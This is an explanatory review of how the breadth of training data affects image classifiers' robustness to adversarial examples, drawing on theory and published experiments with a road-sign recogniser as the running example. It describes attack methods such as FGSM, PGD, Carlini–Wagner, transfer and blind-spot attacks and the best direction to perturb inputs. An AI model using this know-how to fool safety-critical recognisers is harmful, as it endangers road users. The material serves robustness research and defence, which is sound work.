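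A mixture that "dilutes" the best source is also better than the worst one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that source A gives 10 points of effective robustness on drawings and 2 on strange camera angles, source B gives 2 and 10, and an equal mixture gives 6 on each. A developer who knows that the model will face drawings should use A alone. One who doesn't know what to expect may prefer the mixture, since it raises the worst result from 2 to 6. The same experiment can therefore count against variety for a system whose operating conditions are well understood and in favour of it for one that might be used anywhere.

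The proportions of the data matter as well as its sources. Ben-David and colleagues studied a developer who has a few labelled examples from the target conditions and many from elsewhere, and who trains the model to minimise a weighted error, with weight α on the target examples and 1 − α on the others. They proved that the weighted error differs from the true error in the target conditions by at most (1 − α)(½d(S, T) + λ). In the example of the stop signs at night, ½d(S, T) + λ was 0.33, so with α = 0.9 the difference is at most 0.033.

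A high α therefore keeps training focused on the right conditions, but makes the model depend on very few examples, which may be unrepresentative by chance. The best compromise depends on how much data there is of each kind and how much the distributions differ. When Ben-David and colleagues tested this on classifying texts as positive or negative, intermediate weights worked better than using only the target data, using only the other data, or counting every example equally. For a recogniser that has to work on British roads, this would be a reason to include the foreign signs but give each one less weight than a British sign.

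## Theoretical reasons why breadth may help or hinder an attacker

Broader data can make the British recogniser better at night or in fog without making it any harder to attack. Some theories imply that breadth makes a system more vulnerable to adversarial examples, while others imply the opposite. Each depends on assumptions that a particular system may not meet.

### Crowded classes

Suppose a network maps each photograph to a point on a plane and chooses the class with the nearest centre. If the K class centres are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring centres are 2 sin(π/K) apart. The boundary between them lies halfway, so an attacker has to move a point at least sin(π/K) from the centre of its class to reach another class.

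| Number of classes, K | Distance from a centre to the nearest boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.707 |
| 16 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 0.016 |

Extra wrong answers help an attacker only if they are easier to reach. On the circle they are, because with four times as many classes the attacker needs a change only about a quarter as large.

The crowding comes from squeezing the classes into two dimensions. If the network has as many dimensions as classes, each centre can lie on its own axis, at right angles to all the others. Any two centres are then √2 apart, and the distance to the boundary is 0.707 whether there are 4 classes or 4,000. The network could even put a centre at both ends of each axis, so m dimensions have room for 2m classes without reducing this distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) gives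 the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Those dimensions have room for 1,024 classes, so the class centres need not be crowded in this sense.

With more than 2m classes, some centres must move closer together, but the distance between them shrinks gradually when there are many dimensions. In ten dimensions, quadrupling an already very large number of classes reduces the distance between the closest centres by only about 14 percent.

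The example also assumes that the attacker can move the point directly. In practice he alters pixels, and the network determines how far the point moves. If a change of size δ in the photograph moves the point by at most Lδ, the attacker must change the photograph by at least sin(π/K)/L. A network that learned more classes might have a different L, so the geometry alone doesn't determine how hard the attack is.

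More classes therefore reduce robustness through crowding only if the network lacks room for them. Greater input breadth adds no class centres. For example, adding photographs of the same 50 signs in snow might scatter each class more widely around its centre and so put some photographs closer to a boundary, but the boundaries could stay where they were.

### Superposition

Networks also store features, properties of the input such as a red border or a diagonal stripe. Researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Superposition means storing more features than this space has dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so a change in one feature also shifts the values the network computes for others. This causes little trouble on ordinary inputs if each feature is rare, because few are present at once.

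In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the network reconstructs the first feature using the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …) on the input features. With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small. An attacker can then alter the reconstructed feature by slightly changing many unrelated features, choosing the direction of each change according to the sign of that feature's weight.

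If the altered input is a distance δ from the original, the largest possible change in the reading is δ times the length of the list of weights. That length is 1 without superposition. With 800 interfering features and ε = 0.1, it is √(1 + 800 × 0.01) = 3, so an attack of the same size does three times the damage. (This leaves out the threshold that the networks use to suppress weak interference.)

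In the experiments, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that unlimited data might not remove the problem, since superposition can be the best way to store many rare features. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

In experiments on artificial features, making the features rarer produced superposition. Broader training data could also push a network of fixed size towards superposition, because a recogniser trained on signs from 40 countries would seldom see the features peculiar to any one of them. This is an inference, since the experiments did not test real photographs.

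Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature present in 10 to 100 percent of inputs. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and these networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

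Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in real networks. Instead, they took versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet and measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity into separate features, could reconstruct each version's internal activity. The autoencoder did better on the more robust versions, as expected if robust training reduces superposition. But the claim about breadth requires the reverse causal link, that more features make a network less robust, and they could show that only in the toy networks.

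#### Classes per dimension

Stevinson and colleagues' experiment is closer to a test of task breadth, because it varies the number of classes. Each artificial input contained some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this information through m dimensions. The researchers then attacked the network with alterations of a fixed maximum size.

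| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes made both networks much easier to attack, but a broader task could still be far safer than a narrower one if it had enough dimensions. A network with 10 classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for one with 8 classes in two dimensions.

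Robustness also fell as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to two, although the circle example predicts no loss in that range. The results differ because these inputs could contain evidence for several classes at once. Two classes at opposite ends of an axis are far apart, but evidence for one cancels evidence for the other, so the network can lose information about how much of each was present.

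Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best direction of attack. To raise the score of class k relative to class j, the attacker should change the input in proportion to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W is the matrix that maps inputs to the m dimensions, and w_k and w_j are the directions the network uses to read classes k and j. A standard search for adversarial examples found nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match), so the attacks in this task were exploiting the overlap between classes.

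The evidence from real photographs is weaker. The researchers trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and put a narrow layer just before the final classification. When this layer had two dimensions, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the theory predicts. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, so the overlap between classes explained much less of the attack's effects.

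Yet giving the classes more room barely protected the network. Accuracy under attack was 11.5 percent with two dimensions and 13.8 percent with ten. The network must have had other weaknesses, perhaps in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but that vulnerability can arise without it.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a network effectively uses with the formula F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. F is 10 when ten features are equally active, and close to 1 when one of the ten accounts for nearly all the activity.

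Adversarial training does not always reduce F, which suggests that storing more features does not always make a network vulnerable. In their experiments on small images, it reduced F by up to 60 percent when the networks had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled it when there were only two. Capacity also mattered, since networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Robust networks with enough capacity can apparently use extra features for defence, although the experiments don't show whether the additional features caused the robustness. The estimate of F depends on a sparse autoencoder, so it is better for comparing networks than for counting their features.

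#### Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker who can't inspect a model may design an attack on a substitute and hope that it works on the original. In the artificial task, such attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time when the features in the training data occurred independently. When the features occurred together in a strong, regular pattern, separately trained networks arranged them almost identically, and 98 percent of the attacks succeeded.

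Developers who train on the same data might therefore share weaknesses. NCSC also warned that, in transfer learning, an attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can adapt the same model and use it as the substitute. A recogniser that began as a broadly trained public network would have this problem even if the developer adapted it using only British signs.

However, broad training doesn't always make models more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also took a transformer pretrained on about 15 million images and adapted it to CIFAR-10. The arrangement of the ten classes varied randomly between runs, whereas networks trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to arrange them similarly. Under their theory, this variation should make attacks on the final layer transfer less well, but similarities in earlier layers could still help the attacker.

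### Examples per condition

Even a network with ample capacity may not have enough data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied inputs of d measurements, each input belonging to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The measurements for class y follow a normal distribution with mean yθ* and standard deviation σ, where θ* is a list of d numbers that the learner must estimate.

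Suppose that d = 10,000, each number in θ* is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. A single measurement is almost useless for identifying the class, because the class shifts it by 1 and the noise typically shifts it by 5, but all 10,000 together are very informative. A simple learner can multiply each training example by its label and average the results to get a list of weights, w. It then classifies a new input x by whether w·x is positive.

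1. With one training example, the score w·x for a new input of class +1 averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. It is almost never negative, so the learner makes fewer than one error in 1,000.
2. An attacker who can change every measurement by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, so with ε = 0.5 he lowers the score by over 20,000 and makes the learner misclassify practically every input. His changes are only a tenth of the size of the ordinary noise.
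3. Averaging over more examples removes noise from the weights, which reduces their sum and the attacker's influence. Robust accuracy is a little over 50 percent with five examples and above 99 percent with ten.

The gap grows with the number of measurements. If d were 100 times larger and σ rose just enough that one example was still enough for ordinary classification, robust learning would take about ten times as many examples. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) likewise states that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows at least in proportion to √d.

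These results imply that breadth can reduce robustness when the number of examples is fixed. Suppose that a developer has 100 examples, divided equally among conditions, and that each condition has its own unrelated θ*, which the model must learn separately. With 10 conditions, robust accuracy is above 99 percent. With 20, it is a little over 50 percent. With 100, almost every attack succeeds, but ordinary accuracy is still above 99.9 percent, so the developer could not tell from an ordinary test that the data was spread too thinly.

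Related conditions can have the opposite effect. Suppose two signs differ in the same way everywhere, but in each town they also differ in some local way, such as one of them always standing near railings. If these local differences are as large as the noise in the earlier example, and photographs from the same town are otherwise nearly identical, the arithmetic is the same, with towns in place of training examples. A thousand photographs from one town are about as useful as a single example, so a recogniser trained on them would work in almost any other town but would fail there under attack. One trained in ten towns would withstand the attack in more than 99 percent of new towns.

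The same model therefore supports either conclusion about input breadth. If the number of photographs is fixed, adding new conditions makes the recogniser more vulnerable when it has to learn each condition from scratch, and less vulnerable when the added conditions help it separate features common to all conditions from those specific to some. Day and night photographs of road signs have a lot in common, so the second case seems more realistic for the British recogniser, though probably not for every pair of conditions.

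### When more data lowers ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that more data may not make up the loss. They used a similar model with normally distributed measurements and trained a robust learner and a standard one on the same n examples. They defined the gap as the difference between the two learners' average losses on unaltered inputs.

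The result depends on whether the attacker's maximum change, ε, is larger than μ, the amount by which the class shifts each measurement. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap widens at first but eventually narrows as the amount of training data, n, increases. If ε is larger than μ, the gap keeps widening towards a finite limit.

The best robust rule in this model shows why. For each measurement, it multiplies the value in every training example by that example's label and averages the results. If the average lies between −ε and ε, the rule ignores the measurement, because an attacker could reverse so weak a signal. Otherwise it gives the measurement full weight. If μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, noise pushes the average from a single example outside this range about half the time, so the robust learner often uses the measurement. With 100 examples, the average is close to 1 and the robust learner ignores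 the measurement more than 99 percent of the time, even though the extra examples give the standard learner stronger evidence that the measurement is useful.

More data reduces the robust learner's ordinary accuracy because the learner correctly stops relying on the measurement under attack. The lower accuracy is a drawback, but it doesn't make the learner more vulnerable to attack.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the robust learner's own loss on unaltered inputs. They reported that more data always helps when the attacker is weak and eventually hurts when ε is at least μ. For attackers just below that strength, they reported a "double descent", in which the loss falls, rises and then falls again as n increases. This intermediate case is hard to reconcile with the rule above, under which more examples always help if ε is less than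 μ. In both accounts, more data eventually hurts when ε exceeds μ.

In each paper, all the examples come from one distribution, so neither varies breadth. But broader data could have a similar effect by reducing a signal's average strength. Suppose that colour shifts a measurement by 1 in daylight and by 0 under orange street lights, and that ε = 0.6. Given enough daytime photographs, the robust learner would use colour. With an equal mixture of day and night photographs, the average shift is 0.5, which is below ε, so the learner would ignore colour. The recogniser might become less accurate by day, but the attacker could no longer fool it by changing the colour, a benefit that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

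### Excessive invariance

Min and colleagues also devised an artificial problem in which robust training does worse with every increase in data. Points of one class lie a distance μ above a straight line, and points of the other class lie directly opposite, μ below it. The model starts with this line as its boundary and classifies every point correctly. Robust training moves the boundary at least ε away from each training example. If ε is more than 2μ, moving the boundary that far from an example above the line pushes it past the point opposite, which the model then gets wrong.

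Excessive invariance means that a model's answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. It is the reverse of the excessive sensitivity that ordinary adversarial examples exploit. For example, if somebody repainted a 30 mph sign as a 50 mph sign, a recogniser that had learned to ignore small alterations to the digits might still read it as 30.

No model can avoid both errors if developers require it to ignore changes that are too large. A model can tolerate every change of up to ε around two genuine signs a distance D apart only if ε is at most D/2. On the circle, a tolerance of 0.3 is safe with 4 classes, because the boundaries are 0.707 from the centres. With 16 classes the boundaries are 0.195 from the centres, so the same tolerance would cover parts of the neighbouring classes.

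A broader task can therefore reduce the size of attack that a model can sensibly resist. The limit depends on how similar the closest two classes are, not on how many classes there are. Adding a foreign sign with a unique shape may not change it, but adding one that resembles a British sign and has a different meaning could lower it considerably. The developer could train the model on more examples of both signs, including dirty and damaged ones, to teach it which details matter, but this would not make the signs themselves less alike.

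Robust accuracy can conceal the problem because tests usually assume that an altered image keeps its original label. If ε is large enough to turn one genuine sign into another, a model that ignores the change will be marked correct when it is wrong.

### Gaps in the training data

NCSC's advice to match a model's capacity to its data is based on another mechanism, in which narrow data helps the attacker. In a simple example, a model multiplies each of 100 measurements by a weight, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is positive. In the training photographs, 90 of the measurements are always zero because they respond to things that never appear there, such as snow and graffiti.

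The 90 corresponding weights don't affect the model's answers in training, so an ordinary training procedure leaves them at their random starting values, say 0.1 or −0.1. They don't affect its answers on similar test photographs either. But an attacker can lower the total by 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9 by changing each of the 90 measurements by 0.1 in the direction that reduces it. If the total for a typical stop sign is 0.8, the model no longer recognises the sign.

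Giving a model more weights without more varied data leaves more of the weights unconstrained, which enlarges the range of inputs on which the model is unreliable. Training on photographs with snow and graffiti would correct many of these weights.

The new photographs help only with the kinds of variation they contain. Photographs of snow may correct the weights that respond to snow, but natural photographs are unlikely to contain the faint pixel patterns that attackers compute. Adversarial training can supply those patterns, which is one reason it may work where adding photographs does not.

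A developer with narrow data could reduce capacity instead. NCSC suggested considering pruning, which removes unnecessary weights or neurons after training, but warned that many pruning techniques were relatively untested in deployment and often reduced performance. Another option is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, bringing unused ones close to zero. But this remedy for gaps in the data may also increase crowding. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made a vision transformer squeeze its representation from 29 effective dimensions into as few as 6, and the side effects of attacks then followed the overlap between classes much more closely.

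### Conditions for harm and benefit

The theories mostly concern task breadth and input breadth. The openness of data sources matters more for poisoning, which works by a different route.

| Mechanism | Broader training helps the attacker if | Broader training is harmless or protective if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowding and superposition | the network has too few dimensions for the added classes or features | capacity grows with the task |
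| Examples per condition | a fixed number of examples covers more unrelated conditions | the conditions share a signal, or the number of examples grows with them |
| Excessive invariance | new classes closely resemble existing ones and the model must tolerate large changes | the new classes are distinct, or the tolerance is small enough |
| Gaps in the data | the developer enlarges the network by more than the new data can constrain | the new data varies the features that an attacker would exploit |

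Suppose the developer of the British recogniser expands it from 50 classes to 200 but keeps the same network and the same 50,000 photographs. The number of classes per dimension quadruples, the average number of photographs per class falls from 1,000 to 250, and it becomes more likely that some signs resemble each other. He has good theoretical reason to expect a less robust model. If he instead keeps the 50 classes and replaces half of the daytime photographs with night-time ones, no new classes crowd the old ones, and the new photographs fill some of the gaps. The main risk is that day and night have so little in common that the recogniser needs a full set of examples for each.

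## Experiments on training breadth and adversarial examples

A fair test of whether breadth makes a model easier to attack would compare two models that differ only in breadth, holding fixed the number of training examples, the network architecture and the attack strength. Few published experiments hold all three fixed, and those that do usually leave some other difference between the models.

An attack's strength depends partly on how much the attacker may change the image. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel. A limit of 8/255, for example, allows a change of up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Strength also depends on how well the attack searches within the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that increases the model's error fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, and the Carlini–Wagner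 (CW) attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

A weak search for adversarial examples can make a model look robust when it isn't. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) found in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* that wider networks resisted the FGSM and PGD attacks better than narrow ones but were no more robust to CW. Tests should also use examples designed for the model being tested, since examples designed for another model may fail only because they transfer badly.

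### Input breadth

The nearest thing to a controlled test of input breadth uses artificial images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) supplemented CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a million images from one of five generators. They adversarially trained the same network on each mixture and attacked it with perturbations limited to 8/255. To estimate each generator's coverage, they took 10,000 of its images and measured the share of real test images that were the closest match to at least one of them.

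| Generator | Coverage of test images | Distance from real images (FID, lower is more realistic) | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random blurs fitted to each class | 12.2% | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 33.8% | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 39.1% | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 48.3% | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 49.1% | 3.2 | 60.7% |

Without generated images, ten such networks averaged 54.4 percent. Robust accuracy rose with coverage, but the images mostly became more realistic too, so either could be the cause. Comparing the last two rows doesn't settle which, because StyleGAN2's images were slightly more realistic than DDPM's and covered the test set almost as well, yet gave a robust accuracy 2.5 points lower. The team also chose the best proportion of real to generated images separately for each generator, so the mixtures were not identical.

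Gowal and colleagues then varied coverage more directly by keeping 99 percent of the training images as blurs and drawing the other 1 percent from BigGAN, using from none to all ten of its classes. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images improved as the training set included more classes, and larger networks gained more. At full coverage, the largest network scored 17.4 points higher than the smallest, which fits the theory that broader training data requires more capacity.

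The generators had learned only from the original 50,000 images. The developer of the British recogniser might therefore get some of the benefit of broader inputs without accepting photographs from outsiders, though a generator trained without images of snow is unlikely to produce them.

#### More data of the same kind

Sun and colleagues varied the number of training examples without deliberately varying their breadth. They trained networks in the ordinary way on growing subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and added generated images once the real ones ran out. They kept the architecture and attacks the same for each collection. As the data grew, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after an attack first fell and then rose. It began to rise earliest for MNIST, the simplest collection, and latest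 for CIFAR-10.

If a broad data set is also larger, its size alone could make the model look either more or less robust. The later rise may be exaggerated, since the survival rate eventually approached 100 percent. Gowal and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, trained adversarially with 100 million generated images, classified 88.7 percent of ordinary images correctly and 66.1 percent under attack, so it kept only about three quarters of its correct answers. Ordinary training is unlikely to do much better against an equally strong attack.

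#### Blind spots

Adversarial training protects some images better than others. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the network's internal features to measure how far each test image was from its five nearest training images. Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images. Within each dataset, the network and the limit on how much an attack could change an image were the same throughout, so neither can explain the pattern, although distant images may also be harder in other ways.

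In the same study, attacks succeeded on 6.4 percent of Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7 percent of MNIST images and 37.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and the divergence between training and test data increased in the same order. But the comparison covers only three collections, each with a different limit on the attacker.

Their experiment with contrast is more convincing. They changed the black background of each MNIST digit to a dark grey, a tenth of the way to white, and left the white strokes unchanged. The network read 98.5 percent of these digits correctly, compared with 98.2 percent of the originals. But attacks succeeded 82.5 percent of the time, up from 9.7 percent, even though the researchers had lowered the attacker's limit by a tenth. With the background three tenths of the way to white, accuracy was 98.1 percent and attacks succeeded 99.95 percent of the time.

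In this experiment, the gap in the training data had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy but a very large effect on security. Mist similarly reduces the contrast of a road sign, so a recogniser with adversarial training on clear photographs might pass every ordinary test in mist and still be easy to attack there. The researchers also could not reliably identify the altered digits by their distance from the training data, so a simple monitor might not help.

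Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the network with varied backgrounds, so they did not measure how much a broader training set would help. They expected broader data to remove some blind spots but thought no practical amount could cover them all for complicated images.

#### Predicting the paths of vehicles

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, tested input breadth in a different task, predicting road users' future paths from their recent ones. They trained three versions of each of four predictors: one on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts; one on Argoverse 2, a larger and more diverse dataset mostly from the United States; and one on Argoverse 2 with brief fine-tuning on rounD. They tested every version on rounD.

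The attacker altered the recorded past movements by up to a metre. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six predicted paths, before and after an attack designed for the Wayformer predictor trained on rounD.

| Predictor | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then rounD | rounD only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAPT | 3.1 → 3.2 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 1.7 → 1.8 |
| FJMP | 5.8 → 6.5 | 2.6 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 12.7 |
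| AutoBot | 5.0 → 9.3 | 1.9 → 12.3 | 1.6 → 14.5 |
| Wayformer | 3.2 → 8.3 | 1.3 → 9.6 | 1.4 → 10.2 |

For every predictor except ADAPT, the version trained only on Argoverse 2 performed worst without an attack and best under attack. Fine-tuning on rounD restored most of the accuracy without an attack but removed most of the advantage under attack. ADAPT's performance hardly changed with its training data, so architecture mattered at least as much as breadth of training data.

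The models in each row have the same architecture, and every model received the same altered inputs. But Argoverse 2 is larger as well as more diverse, and the attacks were designed for models trained on rounD, so they may have been less effective against the others.

The size of the attack also made strangely little difference. The AutoBot trained on rounD had an error of 14.5 metres whether the limit was 0.25 metres or 1 metre, and whichever predictor the attack targeted. Perhaps the models were reacting to something that all the altered data had in common, such as the smoothing used to keep the paths realistic. If so, the experiment would partly measure resistance to an unfamiliar kind of input rather than to a deliberate attack.

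### Task breadth

Experiments on task breadth have produced conflicting results, partly because they broaden the task in different ways. A developer can train a model to give more kinds of answer about each image, add new classes of object, or divide existing classes more finely.

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained networks to do several tasks at once. They reported that, on two data sets, attacks became harder as the attacker had to disrupt more tasks. Networks trained on several tasks were also more robust when the attacker targeted only one. The paper suggests that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

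The result for single tasks matters more for security, because an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't care what else the recogniser reports. Even if training on more tasks makes a single task harder to attack, the gain might come from which tasks were added rather than how many. Learning to trace a sign's outline could teach a network to rely on shape, while learning to name the weather might not help.

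#### More classes

Training a network to distinguish more classes seems to make it easier to attack. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares nine MNIST classifiers that distinguish different numbers of digits. In one series, the training set grew with each added digit, while in the other it stayed at 10,000 examples. Robustness fell in both series as the number of digits increased.

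In the series with a fixed total number of training examples, a classifier of two digits has 5,000 examples of each and a classifier of ten has only 1,000, so scarcity could explain the decline. Scarcity is a less plausible explanation in the other series, where each added digit comes with new examples. The networks differed only in the size of their final layer, and the experiment was designed to keep their ordinary accuracy similar. However, it used FGSM, a weak attack, on very simple images.

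Sun and colleagues found a similar decline, with some random fluctuation, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They used stronger attacks, including CW, but increased the number of training examples along with the number of classes. As a defence, they suggested combining several models that each do a simpler task.

The closeness of the classes matters as well as their number. In *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019), accuracy under a fixed number of attack steps was lower on data sets whose classes lay closer together. The data sets differed in other ways too, but the result agrees with the geometric argument about similar signs.

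#### Finer labels on the same images

Dividing existing classes more finely changes the task without changing the images. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) compares adversarially trained networks that recognise dogs. One learned only "dog" and "not dog", while another learned separate labels for cats, aeroplanes and so on. To keep the comparison fair, the paper considers only the boundary between dogs and everything else, ignoring attacks that change a label from "cat" to "aeroplane", for example. It concludes that robustness declines as the task becomes more complex.

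*Feature Averaging* (2024) reports the opposite. It compares networks trained on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with networks trained on the same classes merged into two groups of five. To get a two-way answer from a ten-class network, the researchers summed its scores for each group and took the difference. The ten-class networks had higher robust accuracy against PGD on both datasets.

The disagreement may come from the training method. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* uses adversarial training, whereas *Feature Averaging* examines a weakness in ordinary gradient descent, which tends to average the features of classes grouped under one label. If so, the developer of a system that only has to decide whether to stop could still benefit from using detailed labels in ordinary training and merging the system's answers afterwards.

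The fineness of labels has less effect on natural robustness. According to *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 before pretraining made the adapted models only slightly less robust to natural shifts. Merging them into 37 classes did not reduce robustness further, but merging them into 17 reduced it noticeably. A developer who wants fewer classes for security may therefore lose little natural robustness by merging them, unless the labels become very coarse.

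### CLIP under attack

CLIP's robustness to natural shifts does not protect it from attackers. *AspectCLIP* (2026) describes its performance on sketches and cartoons as impressive. But *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports results for two sizes of CLIP under PGD attacks that change each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

| Test images | Smaller CLIP, ordinary | Smaller CLIP, attacked | Larger CLIP, ordinary | Larger CLIP, attacked |
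| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General objects | 76.7% | 4.0% | 83.7% | 4.0% |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8% | 0.3% | 84.2% | 0.3% |
| Scenes | 38.8% | 0.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Specialised domains | 35.9% | 6.6% | 46.8% | 0.3% |

The larger network was more accurate on every group of ordinary images but no more robust on any of them. These figures do not show that broad training data made CLIP vulnerable, because the comparison includes no narrowly trained CLIP. Narrowly trained networks are also easy to fool, as Stevinson and colleagues found with CIFAR-10.

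CLIP's range of uses does make it harder to defend. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) expresses the defender's problem as choosing the network's parameters θ to minimise

E_T [ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] ]

Here T is a classification task, x an image from that task, y its label, δ the attacker's change to the image and L the loss. The attacker knows the task and the correct label when choosing δ. The defender must choose the parameters θ first, without knowing the task, and so can only minimise the average loss over tasks that might arise. The defender is at this disadvantage because the model's use is left open. A developer who adapts CLIP to 50 British signs knows the task as well as the attacker does and can train for it.

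Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial examples makes it more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. After fine-tuning with a method called FARE, the larger CLIP model classified general objects with 74.6 percent accuracy under attack. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.7 to 75.3 percent for general objects and from 84.2 to 63.9 percent for fine-grained classes.

Some of the scores under attack in this comparison are probably too high. When fine-tuned with another method, TeCoA, the larger CLIP model scored 30.6 percent on ordinary images from specialised domains and 31.4 percent under attack. An attack designed for the fine-tuned network should not have raised its score.

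How well the defence works also depends on what the original training covered. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that came first or second in nearly all tests on 16 data sets. The two exceptions were data sets of tissue slides and satellite images, which are very different from the images CLIP learned from.

### Shortcuts that resist attack

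Adversarial training can also make a model worse in new conditions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied its effect on spurious features, the ones that shortcuts rely on. The effect depends on how one limits the attacker:

- If the limit applies to the sum of the changes to all pixels (the ℓ1 norm), or to the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ2 norm), adversarial training makes the model rely more on spurious features.
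- If it applies to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm), this happens only when the spurious features are larger in scale than the genuine ones.

When the 20 mph signs in the training images always stand in front of railings, altering a few strokes of a digit may take a much smaller change than hiding the railings. Adversarial training could therefore teach the recogniser to rely on the railings rather than the digits.

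Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations in the training data can improve adversarial robustness, as long as they still hold in testing. This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to showing the claimed trade-off. Broadening the inputs with photographs of 20 mph signs without railings would break the shortcut and help the recogniser on new streets, but it might also take away a feature that an attacker finds hard to change. The researchers did not vary breadth in this way, so this is an inference from their result. It also assumes that the attacker can make only small changes to the image, because an attacker who can put up railings could exploit the shortcut.

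### Breadth of the attacks used in training

Developers who use adversarial training must also decide how many kinds of attack to include. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, studied this using five detectors of faked faces and three attacks: FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which targets detectors of generated images. They trained the detectors on one video collection, FaceForensics++, and tested them on it and on a second, Celeb-DF-V2. Adversarial examples always made up 20 percent of the training set, and the perturbation limit was always 9/255, so adding attacks increased the variety of the examples but not their number or strength.

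The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

| Attacks used in training | Same videos, same architecture | Same videos, different architecture | New videos, same architecture | New videos, different architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
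| All three, designed on several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

"Same architecture" means that the attacker designed the changes on a detector of the same type as the target. On familiar videos, varying the attacks used in training helped a great deal, and designing them on several architectures helped most when the attacker's architecture differed from the target's. On new videos, all three groups of adversarially trained detectors made more errors under attack than detectors without adversarial training. Varying the attacks did not make up for the lack of varied training videos, though the researchers did not test whether training on both video collections would have helped.

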